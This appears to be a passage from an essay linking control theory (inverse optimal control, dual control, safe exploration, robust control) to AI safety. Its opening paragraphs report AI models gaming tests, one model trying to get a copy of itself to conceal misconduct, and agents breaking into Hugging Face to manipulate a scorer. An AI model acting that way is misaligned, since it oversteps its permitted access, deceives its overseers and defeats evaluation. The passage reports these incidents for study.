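METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may penalise the model on tasks it could have done honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with abilities it has not shown. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly depends on the test. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as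 a result.

These results support Wiener's general warning better than his picture of a literal-minded machine. GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that its instructions ruled out, whereas a literal-minded machine would have followed them to the letter. A plausible explanation is that its training rewarded passing scores whether or not it obeyed the rules, but tests on the finished model cannot confirm this.

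The results also relate to Wiener's point about understanding. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, but warned that if later models show less visible misbehaviour, they may simply have learned to avoid detection.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigate at its offices for a total of six days, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept such cheats. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents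 seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An agent might break into a company's computers for either of those reasons, so nobody could tell from the break-in alone which goal the agents had. Control engineers have studied a mathematical version of this problem since 1964, when Rudolf Kalman published *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* The designer of a linear quadratic regulator chooses a cost and calculates the best policy. Kalman studied the inverse problem of optimal control, in which he started from the plant and the policy and asked which quadratic costs, if any, that policy minimises.

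The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) shows why it is hard. With the regulator's cost of Qx² + Ru² per step, the policy u = −0.7x is optimal for the earlier weights, Q = 0.56 and R = 1, and also for Q = 5.6 and R = 10, because multiplying the whole cost by ten changes no decision. Costs of a different shape fit as well. The same policy is optimal for

x² + 2.4xu + 2u²

which equals the original cost plus x(t+1)² − x(t)². When the gap dies away, these extra terms cancel from one step to the next and leave a constant that the controller cannot influence.

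Some sensible policies do not minimise any cost function of the original form. The policy u = −0.3x stabilises the plant by shrinking the gap by a tenth at every step, but no positive Q and R make it optimal. The optimal gain for any positive Q and R lies between about 0.37 and 1.2.

An observer with the wrong model will also infer the wrong goal. Someone who believes the coefficient is 1.4 and sees the policy u = −0.7x will calculate Q = 0.02 for R = 1, instead of the correct 0.56, and wrongly conclude that the designer hardly cared about the gap.

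Andrew Ng and Russell posed the corresponding question for learning agents in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They began with the problem that any constant reward is consistent with any observed policy. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal.

For a plant with finitely many states, Ng and Russell described all the rewards that fit. Call the action the agent takes in each state action 1. Its policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

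(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of each next state under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the agent keeps to its policy. The condition therefore requires the agent's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any alternative would reach. For example, if an agent can move freely between rooms A and B but always goes to B and stays there, any rewards that are at least as high in B as in A satisfy the condition, such as 0 in A and 1 in B, or −5 in A and −4 in B.

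Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards by favouring those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and by penalising large rewards. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it is a convention, because the observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer the reward it selects to the others.

Many researchers now use "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as synonyms. Kalman's version deals with linear plants and quadratic costs, while Ng and Russell's main result covers finite sets of states and arbitrary rewards. Ng and Russell also gave a method for cases where the observer has only sample trajectories, not the full policy. The shared terminology does not show whether they built on Kalman's work or reached the problem independently.

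Watching the same behaviour for longer does not remove the ambiguity, but changing the situation can reduce it. For instance, investigators could give similar agents the answers to a test and see whether they still attack the scorer.

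## Dual control and safe exploration

When a controller lacks an accurate model of the system it controls, called the plant, it has to experiment on the plant while controlling it. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum built a theory around this problem. He called it dual control because every input both steers the plant and determines how much the controller can learn from the next measurement.

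### Caution and probing

The simplest example is a plant without memory:

y = bu + e

The controller chooses the input *u* to try to bring the output *y* to a target *r*. The noise *e* is random with variance 1. The value of *b* is unknown, but the controller has an estimate *m* of it, with variance *s*.

Under certainty equivalence, the controller treats its estimate as exact and applies u = r/m. A cautious controller minimises the average squared miss instead:

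E[(y − r)²] = (mu − r)² + su² + 1

The term su² is the expected cost added by uncertainty about *b*, and it grows with the size of the input. The input that minimizes the total expected cost is u = mr/(m² + s), which is always smaller than r/m. With m = 0.5, s = 1 and r = 1, the certainty-equivalent input is 2 and has an expected cost of 5, while the cautious input is 0.4 and has an expected cost of 1.8. Applying no input has an expected cost of 2, so the cautious input avoids a large expected loss but is only slightly better than doing nothing.

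The controller also learns more from the larger of the two inputs. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies this plant, in which one measurement reduces the variance from *s* to s/(1 + su²). An input of 2 cuts the variance from 1 to 0.2, while an input of 0.4 leaves it at 0.86. Control engineers call an input "probing" when the immediate task does not justify it but the information it provides improves later control enough to make it worthwhile.

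Suppose the controller updates its estimate after the first round, then plays ten more rounds with the cautious rule and no further updates. The expected costs are:

| First input | Cost of first round | Variance afterwards | Cost of each later round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 (cautious) | 1.80 | 0.86 | 1.75 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 18.1 |
| 2 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.00 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 18.9 |

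An input of 1 is a poor choice for the first round alone but the best of the four overall. More probing is worthwhile when the controller can use the information for longer. With only one later round, the best first input is about 0.5. In the last round, the best input is 0.4, because no later decision can benefit from what it reveals.

### The turn-off phenomenon

A purely cautious controller can get stuck. Suppose its first input of 0.4 produces a reading of −1. If *b* is really 0.5, a reading that low or lower occurs about one time in nine. The controller's estimate of *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and its next input is only 0.1. That input reduces the variance from 0.862 to 0.855, so the controller has almost as much reason for caution as before. At an input of 0.1, it would need about 400 rounds to gather as much information as a single input of 2 provides.

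In *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Klenske and Hennig (2015) describe what control engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. In a plant with memory, a sufficiently uncertain controller stops acting even when the state is far from its target. A controller that uses certainty equivalence can instead act too strongly. With an estimate of 0.09, it would apply an input of about 12, which would be very informative but might wreck the plant.

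### Why the optimum is out of reach

Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming gives the right mixture of caution and probing, provided that the controller's knowledge of the plant counts as part of the state. In the example, this knowledge consists of *m* and *s*. If J(m, s) is the lowest expected cost from here on, and J⁺ is the same quantity with one round fewer to play, then

J(m, s) = min over u of { (mu − r)² + su² + 1 + E[J⁺(m′, s′)] }

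where m′ and s′ are the estimate and variance after the next measurement. The first terms produce caution. The last produces probing, because a larger input leads to a smaller s′.

Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, writes that the optimal solution is fairly easy to characterise but takes heavy computation to find. Wang and colleagues note that the recursion generally has no closed-form solution, even for the plant y = bu + e. Klenske and Hennig explain why with a similar example, in which the best second input is a ratio of polynomials in the first input and the noise. The controller has to average the resulting cost over everything it might observe, and each additional round raises the degree of the polynomials.

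A computer can approximate the answer for a single unknown number, but the work grows very quickly with the size of the plant. A linear plant with three state variables and two inputs has 15 unknown coefficients, so the controller must track 15 estimates and 120 variances and covariances. A table with ten values for each of these 135 numbers would have 10¹³⁵ entries.

Control engineers have therefore developed approximations. Many start from a cautious controller and add some form of probing, according to Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002). Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom's 1973 method first plans a trajectory as if the estimates were exact, then approximates the cost of uncertainty around that trajectory and searches for the current input that minimises the total cost. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) splits the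 expected cost into one part for missing the estimated best operating point and another for uncertainty about where that point is.

Probing is useless if the controller knows a linear plant exactly and only its measurements of the state are noisy. The controller can then subtract the effect of its own inputs, so no input improves its estimates, and certainty equivalence is optimal for a quadratic cost. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that, for such costs, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when inputs do not affect the estimation error. Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample to one direction of this claim. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), researchers in active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, rediscovered certainty equivalence about fifty years later under different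 names.

### Exploration that must not break the plant

A bad input can put a real machine out of operation, whereas in Feldbaum's problem it only adds to the loss and control continues. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens, who wanted a learning agent to run industrial plants, addressed this problem in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They called a transition "fatal" if its reward fell below a set threshold, and a state "supercritical" if no policy starting from it could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition.

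Their test case was a simplified gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but above half fuel a damaging hum in the combustion chamber grows at every step. The agent can change the fuel level by only 0.05 at a time. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 3, their equations give a reward of about 3.3, above the optimal policy's average of 1.166, but the agent can no longer save the turbine. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step, the humming exceeds 14 after three steps and the reward falls to about −6, below the threshold of −1.

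An agent that judges states by their current reward would walk into this trap. Hans and colleagues gave their agent a safety function to estimate the worst reward that will follow an action, and a backup policy to return it to known safe states. The agent explored outwards one level at a time. In both experiments it avoided every fatal transition and gathered enough data to learn a policy at or near the optimum. When the agent had to learn its backup policy from a short demonstration, it explored a smaller area, because the learned policy was less safe and ruled out more actions.

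Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as the ability to return. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that an agent could eventually get from any state to any other, but a crashed helicopter cannot return to flight. Moldovan and Abbeel called a policy safe if an agent following it, when recalled at a random time, would reach home with at least a chosen probability.

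Moldovan and Abbeel criticized the safety function of Hans and colleagues because it relied on the best estimate of the dynamics and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate. In control theory, this is certainty equivalence applied to safety. They gave an example in which a policy is safe in the average model but unsafe given what the agent actually knows. In another example, the agent is certain that a way home exists but does not know which of two routes it is, so setting out is still unsafe.

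Finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average probabilities. If an action is certain to lead home in one model and never does in another, and both models are equally likely, the average chance is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the agent gets no credit for the action. The penalty works much like *s* in the cautious controller, while a separate bonus for unfamiliar states encourages probing.

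Another line of work began with SafeOpt (2015), an algorithm for tuning a system without trying dangerous settings. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extended this approach to agents that move between states, such as a rover on an unknown map. It also drew on Moldovan and Abbeel's idea of return. The agent explores outwards from a few states known to be safe.

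*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that an agent of this kind stays safe with high probability. The proof assumes a known limit *L* on how fast safety can change with distance. If *L* is 2 and the minimum acceptable safety level is 1, an agent that is confident that safety is at least 3 at one state can certify every state within a distance of 1 as safe. As it visits those states and becomes more confident about them, it can certify others further out. But if the designer cautiously sets *L* at 20, the radius shrinks to 0.1 and may contain no new state. The agent then stops exploring, for much the same reason that a controller turns itself off.

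### Whether this repeats dual control

Hans and colleagues cite seven works, none of them on dual control. Moldovan and Abbeel discuss control research on predictive control and reachability (calculating which states a system can get to), but their review of earlier work does not mention dual control either. Amodei and colleagues did mention H-infinity control, but it has no equivalent of probing.

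Other learning researchers knew the older theory. Klenske and Hennig write that Feldbaum's idea is "now also known as Bayesian reinforcement learning", in which an agent maintains probabilities over possible environments and, when planning, accounts for how its actions will change those probabilities. They add that researchers in this field were "certainly aware" of Tse and Bar-Shalom's work, though few people used it.

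The two literatures have since begun to merge. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) and *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) both cite papers on dual control and papers on safe exploration. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues keep an agent safe by requiring each plan to satisfy the constraints under every model in a sample of plausible models, and they tested the method on a real robot. Melanie Zeilinger, one of the co-authors, has also published on dual control.

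Even so, some ideas recently presented as new are already familiar in control theory. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) presents its results as overturning the view that learning a model and enlarging the safe region are separate tasks, but Feldbaum's theory of dual control started from the fact that learning about a plant and controlling it cannot be separated.

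Safe exploration therefore repeats dual control's ideas about caution and probing, but not its treatment of irreversible harm. Feldbaum's method could handle a fatal state if a designer assigned that state an enormous penalty, but the theory offers no practical way to compute which states lead to it. For irreversible harm, the closer precursor is reachability analysis, which Moldovan and Abbeel did cite.

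### The reply from learning theory

Learning theorists have a different reply, which is that careful probing may be unnecessary. They measure a learner by its regret, the extra cost it pays for not knowing the plant at the start:

Regret(T) = (total cost over T steps) − T × J*

Here J* is the average cost per step of the best controller for the true plant. If J* is 1 and the learner accumulates a total cost of 10,100 over 10,000 steps, its regret is 100. Regret that grows like √T is good because the average excess cost per step shrinks towards zero.

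*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that, for a linear quadratic regulator with unknown matrices A and B, when the model error is small enough, the excess cost of the certainty-equivalent controller grows with the square of that error. In the earlier one-number plant, an error of 0.2 in the coefficient raises the cost by about 13 per cent, an error of 0.1 by 2.5 per cent, and an error of 0.05 by about 0.6 per cent.

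Because small errors are so cheap, a crude method of exploring is enough. The learner uses certainty equivalence and adds random noise with variance σ² to its inputs. Leaving out constants, its regret is about

1/σ² + Tσ²

The first term is the regret from remaining model error, which more noise reduces, and the second is the regret from the noise itself. Setting σ² to 1/√T balances them and gives regret of order √T. An earlier robust design had an excess cost proportional to the error rather than to its square, and its regret bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret would be 1,000 under the √T bound and 10,000 under the earlier one.

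Some researchers had hoped for regret that grows only logarithmically in T. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved this impossible. When a controller is close to optimal, the data it generates lack information the learner needs. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) plus noise, and the policy is again u = −0.7x. The plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 then behaves exactly like the plant with a = 1.9 and b = 2, since both multiply the state by 0.5. But the best gain for the second plant is about 0.8. To tell the plants apart, the learner has to depart from u = −0.7x, which adds to its regret. Simchowitz and Foster acknowledge that others had already described this conflict between control and identification.

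They also showed that certainty equivalence with random noise matches the best possible growth in T and in the numbers of states and inputs. On these plants, more elaborate probing can improve only the constant factors, though these may matter a lot in a short run. The result does not carry over to reinforcement learning in general. Simchowitz and Foster point out that the same kind of random exploration can take exponentially longer than a better method in problems with discrete states and actions. A linear plant is easier to learn because its own noise constantly disturbs every part of the state.

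### Why low regret does not make learning safe

Both results depend on the learner avoiding instability from the start. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm requires a controller that already stabilises the unknown plant, and uses it while collecting initial data. Mania and colleagues warn that certainty equivalence needs a much more accurate model than the robust design does to guarantee stability. In the one-number example, the excess cost is modest for small errors but becomes infinite at a coefficient of 1.7, where the policy stops stabilising the plant.

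*Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) combines the two traditions to close this gap. It cites Feldbaum as well as Mania and colleagues, and its method directs exploration at the uncertainties that prevent certainty equivalence from stabilising the plant.

Even a stable learner with low regret can do damage, because regret adds up costs over the whole run. If the cost is the square of the state, an excursion to 30 adds 900, which fits within a regret of 1,000 over a million steps. The same excursion would destroy a machine that breaks at 10. The linear quadratic regulator problem has no such limit on the state, and its Gaussian noise will eventually push the state past any fixed limit. Regret bounds for it therefore cannot guarantee that a plant with hard limits will survive.

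A strict safety requirement can also make low regret impossible. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) gives the example of a device that may be healthy or worn. At each step the controller chooses a command *u* between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of *u*. A healthy device can run at full power forever, but on a worn one each command uses up part of a fixed thermal margin, in proportion to *u*². The controller can tell which device it has only by applying commands and reading a noisy sensor.

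With a margin of 1, unit wear, noise with variance 1 and a run of 1,000 steps, a controller told that the device is healthy earns 1,000, while one that always allows for a worn device earns at most about 32. To exceed the worn device's budget with only a one-in-a-million risk of breaking it, the controller needs about 14 units of statistical evidence. The experiments it can run within that budget provide at most 0.5, no matter how long it waits. By Saligrama's bound, any controller that is safe for both devices has an expected loss of at least about 290 of the 1,000 when the device is healthy, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

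Such a controller is stuck much like the cautious one that turned itself off, but probing cannot help it because the informative inputs would destroy a worn device. The outcome changes when a safe experiment is also informative and repeatable. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is safe and also shows how well the brakes work. A controller in that setting can learn while staying safe with high probability, and its regret grows only slightly faster than √T.

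## Robust control and reinforcement learning under a wrong model

When a plant is too dangerous to experiment on, its controller has to rely on a model whose errors nobody has measured. In robust control, the designer describes a set of plants around the model and looks for one controller that works on all of them. Control engineers developed this approach in the late 1970s and 1980s, after small differences between the model and the plant had caused both adaptive and optimal controllers to fail.

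### The X-15 and its adaptive autopilot

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew at up to Mach 6.7 and 350,000 feet. Moving a control surface has little effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a large effect lower down, so no single controller gain suits the whole flight. One of the three aircraft therefore carried an adaptive autopilot, which raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly and then lowered it. Simple aircraft models leave out structural resonance and limits on how fast the actuators can move, and NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports that engineers had trouble with both before the first flights.

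On 15 November 1967, an X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin. About half a minute later the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, from which he could in theory have recovered. Seven seconds after that, the autopilot began to oscillate because its gain was too high for the thicker air, moving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

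NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment and says the autopilot contributed. The autopilot had worked on earlier flights, and NASA has since borrowed from its design for the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and designed an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, the field turned to adaptive controllers that are stable by design after hard lessons about trading stability for performance.

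However, a stability proof holds only for plants that meet its assumptions. In 1982 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein tested adaptive controllers on a plant slightly more complicated than the proofs allowed. The designer's model was a simple lag that takes about a second to respond. The simulated plant also had a component about 15 times faster, of a kind that engineers routinely leave out of their models. The loop would be stable at any feedback gain without this component, but with it the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 17 and oscillates about two and a half times a second.

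The adaptive controller kept raising its gain as long as the output differed from the desired one, and its design set no upper limit. When the reference signal oscillated at the critical frequency, the gain grew until the loop became unstable. A small, steady oscillation in the measurements also made the loop unstable, but only after a long period in which it seemed to work. Other researchers then modified the adaptation rules, for example by switching off adaptation when the error was small. Stein spent his career at Honeywell and MIT, and Halpern and Moore (2026), in *Gunter Stein, control systems and theory expert, dies at 84*, credit him with helping to introduce robust control for plants with many inputs and outputs.

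### Doyle's counterexample

Optimal control seemed robust to model errors, because a linear quadratic regulator in continuous time stays stable as long as the actuator has at least half its expected strength. But this guarantee assumes that the controller observes the state exactly. When the measurements are noisy, engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the readings. The combination, called LQG control, is optimal if the model is right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

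The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through his example. The plant has two state variables, and the controller receives only a noisy reading *y* of the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here dx/dt is the rate of change of x, *w* is random noise of intensity σ that disturbs the plant, and *v* is measurement noise of intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

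If the controller could measure the state exactly, its best policy would be u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter runs a copy of the model and corrects both state estimates by d times the difference between the reading and the prediction, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The LQG controller applies the same policy to the estimates.

Now suppose that the actuator is slightly stronger or weaker than the model has it, so that a command of *u* has the effect mu. The stability of the loop depends on a polynomial of degree four, and the loop can be stable only if all the coefficients are positive. Two of them contain *m*, which gives the conditions

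d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The second condition fails once *m* reaches 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and an actuator only 1 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable. Under the full set of stability conditions, *m* must also stay above about 0.93. With exact knowledge of the state, the same policy would keep the loop stable for any *m* above 0.2. If f and d are both 10,000, an error of one part in a million is enough to destabilise the LQG loop.

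The result also holds for less extreme numbers, because f and d are always above 4. With any choice of weights and noise, the controlled plant becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 6.25 per cent too strong. Penalising control less or assuming more noise reduces this margin further, although Doyle noted that engineers had often done both to try to make a design less sensitive. He concluded that designers had to check the margins of every LQG controller they built. Many such controllers are robust, but their optimality does not guarantee it.

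### Small gains and worst-case disturbances

Robust control accounts for error in the model from the start of the design. Its basic tool is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966. The theorem applies to two stable systems that feed each other, in this case the loop as designed and the error in the model. Each system's gain is the most it can amplify a signal. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a signal shrinks each time it goes around, so the combined loop is stable.

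Take the earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) under the policy u = −0.7x, and suppose that the true coefficient is 1.2 + δ. Then

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + δx(t)

A constant input of 1 to the designed loop builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the loop's gain is 2. The theorem guarantees stability if 2|δ| is below 1, which means a coefficient between 0.7 and 1.7. For a constant coefficient, the true limits are −0.3 and 1.7, so the theorem's upper limit is exact but its lower limit is stricter than necessary. However, the guarantee also covers errors that vary over time or have their own dynamics, such as the fast component that Rohrs and his colleagues added.

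Errors in plants with several inputs and outputs can also combine. Recht's 2026 lecture post *Structured Uncertainties* describes a loop that tolerates errors of up to 2 if they affect every channel equally, but only 0.004 if they can couple the channels. For example, if the second input affected the first output with a gain of 250, an error that fed 0.004 of that output back to the second input would return the signal at full strength. An engineer who tested each channel separately would miss this. Doyle's structured singular value measures how much error a loop can tolerate when the designer specifies which errors may occur together.

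H-infinity control, which Zames proposed in 1981, minimises the largest amount by which a disturbance can raise the cost. *You Play to Win the Game* presents it as a game with many rounds. In each round both players see the state, the controller chooses *u*, and an opponent chooses the disturbance *w*. If the opponent draws *w* at random from a normal distribution, the game is the LQR problem. If the opponent chooses the most harmful *w*, it is H-infinity control. The opponent has to pay for each disturbance, since otherwise an unlimited one would always win:

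min over u, max over w of Σ ( Qx² + Ru² − g²w² )

The designer looks for the lowest penalty g² at which the controller can still keep the total bounded. For x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with the earlier weights Q = 0.56 and R = 1, the lowest penalty is g² = 2 and the corresponding policy is u = −1.2x.

| Policy | Average cost under random noise of variance 1 | Cost per step under a constant push of 1 | Error in the coefficient that the small-gain theorem allows |
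|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7x (LQR) | 1.4 | 4.2 | below 0.5 |
| u = −1.2x (H-infinity) | 2.0 | 2.0 | below 1 |

The H-infinity policy has a 43 per cent higher cost in ordinary noise but less than half the cost under a constant push. If constant pushes never occur, the designer accepts worse performance for no benefit, and Recht thinks this conservatism is why people dislike robust control.

### Worst cases in reinforcement learning

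Reinforcement learning researchers represent uncertainty about the model by a set of possible probabilities. Suppose the model gives action A a 99 per cent chance of a reward of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 500, while action B has a certain reward of 4. A's expected reward is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so an agent that trusts the model chooses A. If the probability of failure could be as high as 3 per cent, A's worst expected reward is −5.3, and an agent that guards against the worst case chooses B. The two actions have equal expected rewards when the probability of failure is about 1.2 per cent, so underestimating that probability by 0.2 percentage points is enough to make A the wrong choice.

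In 2005, Garud Iyengar and the pair Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui extended this reasoning to problems with many steps, now called robust Markov decision processes. They added a minimum to Bellman's recursion:

V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + γ min over p in P(x, a) of Σ p(x′)V(x′) }

Here P(x, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state after action *a* in state *x*. The recursion works because the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. This can make the policy too cautious. A self-driving car would have to plan for ice on whichever of two roads it took, even if the designer knew that only one of them was icy. But if the designer links the probabilities in different states, finding the best policy becomes NP-hard in general.

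El Ghaoui had already worked on robust control, and his paper with Nilim has "robust control" in its title, so they imported the idea from control theory. Alignment researchers have since run into similar computational limits. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Pathak (2026) describes work with Vanessa Kosoy on agents that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. They found a class of robust problems that an agent can learn efficiently, and showed that most ways of extending it make the problem NP-hard. Unlike control engineers, they want robustness because an AI agent is part of the world it is learning about, which standard learning theory does not handle well.

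Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied the game from H-infinity control to reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2000. One learner controlled a simulated pendulum while another learned to disturb it. Near the upright position, where the pendulum's dynamics are almost linear, their method learned the same policy that H-infinity theory gives. In the full task of swinging the pendulum up, it still worked after changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail.

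Lerrel Pinto and colleagues revived the approach in 2017 with neural networks and simulated walking robots. Their opponent learned to apply forces that would make the robot fall. They too named H-infinity control as their inspiration, but their method lacked its guarantees. In 2020 Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar, a control theorist who had helped develop the game version of H-infinity control, tested the training scheme on linear plants with quadratic costs. They found that the scheme can easily destabilise the plant when the two players take turns to improve.

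### Training in simulation

Robotics researchers more often use domain randomisation. They train a policy in a simulator whose settings, such as friction or mass, change between runs, hoping that the real robot falls within the range. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht calls this a variant of dual control, because both minimise the expected cost over a distribution of possible plants. The match is close only if the policy has a memory, because it can then infer from recent experience which plant it is controlling, and may learn to probe the plant for more information. A policy without memory can only be a compromise that works tolerably on average.

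Domain randomisation probably did not come from control theory. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers, was already randomising simulators so that the controllers would not depend on the simulators' inaccuracies.

An agent trained on average payoff can learn to accept a rare danger. If action A has a 1 per cent chance of failure in 95 per cent of simulated runs and a 3 per cent chance in the rest, its expected payoff is about 4.4, so the agent learns to choose A even though its training included the dangerous case. The designer can have the simulator search for difficult settings and train the agent more on those, which brings the method closer to the worst-case game. Either way, someone has to decide which settings are plausible, and Recht doubts that anyone knows the right distribution for a coefficient of friction.

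Transfer to real robots has nevertheless worked in some demanding tasks. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. On the real hand, the policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 targets in a row, and one trained without it reached none. In simulation the median was 50, the most the test allowed, so randomisation closed only part of the gap between simulation and the real hand.

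In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, a racing drone trained in simulation, had won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. They had flown the drone, measured the simulator's errors, corrected for them and trained the policy further. *Reticulating Splines* describes the same cycle of deploying, patching the simulator and trying again, and acknowledges that it has been "working great so far". The cycle depends on surviving the failures that reveal the simulator's errors, which is easier with a drone that is cheap to replace than with an X-15.

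In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that developers will soon train robots much as they train language models, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning in simulators. This would make the simulator's errors more important, but adding detail to the simulator does not always help. Recht mentions an autonomous-driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one. He also warns that two plants can behave almost identically on their own and completely differently in a closed loop. A model needs to be accurate where its errors would affect control, and designers usually cannot identify those areas in advance.

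Policies can also exploit a simulator's errors. In his 2018 survey, Recht describes how his group used random search to find policies for simulated walking robots. The policies were simple linear rules like those of LQR, yet they matched the best published results on the standard benchmarks, sometimes with peculiar gaits. He concluded that success on these benchmarks had more to do with the simulator's approximations than with learning to walk. At least four research communities had invented random search independently. The earliest version he found was by the Soviet researcher Leonard Rastrigin, who published it in 1963 and used a pendulum as his main example.

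### Recht's comparison

Recht compared the methods on LQR problems with known answers, but withheld the matrices from the methods. In the first problem, the controller had to push a unit mass to a target. After a single run of 10 steps, least squares had estimated the model to three digits, and treating the estimate as true gave a nearly optimal policy. Least-squares policy iteration, which learns values instead of a model, also gave a nearly optimal policy. Policy gradient, which changes the policy directly after each trial, needed thousands of times as much data, and Recht could not get it to converge without extra adjustments.

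The second problem was an idealised data centre with three heat sources in a row, each with its own cooler, and cost weights of Q = I and R = 1000I. At every step, each source's temperature grows by 1 per cent and also rises by 1 per cent of each neighbour's temperature. Without cooling, the fastest-growing pattern of temperatures grows by a factor of about 1.024 per step. Suppose a learner estimates this factor as 0.99, which would mean that the pattern shrinks without cooling. Because R penalises cooling heavily, the learner calculates a gain of only 0.023. The true factor under this policy is 1.001, so the data centre slowly overheats. With the correct factor, the gain would have been 0.063 and the temperatures would have settled.

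Certainty equivalence often produced unstable policies on this problem. Recht compared it with a robust method that he had developed with Sarah Dean and others. The method first estimates the matrices, then estimates how far they could be from the truth, and finally chooses the controller with the best worst-case performance over all the plants within that distance. For a plant with *n* state variables and *k* inputs, and with *T* observations, its relative excess cost is at most proportional to

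√((n + k)/T)

apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as much data halves the bound. The method produced stable policies far more reliably. It performed only slightly worse when it had to estimate the size of the error from the data than when Recht supplied the true size. The model-free methods were still far behind with ten times as much data, and least-squares policy iteration did worse than random search.

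The comparison favours methods that fit a linear model, because both plants were linear. Recht also acknowledged that certainty equivalence seems to work well in industry. The robust method is therefore most useful early on, when data are scarce and the main risk is instability.

### Whether the two approaches can be combined

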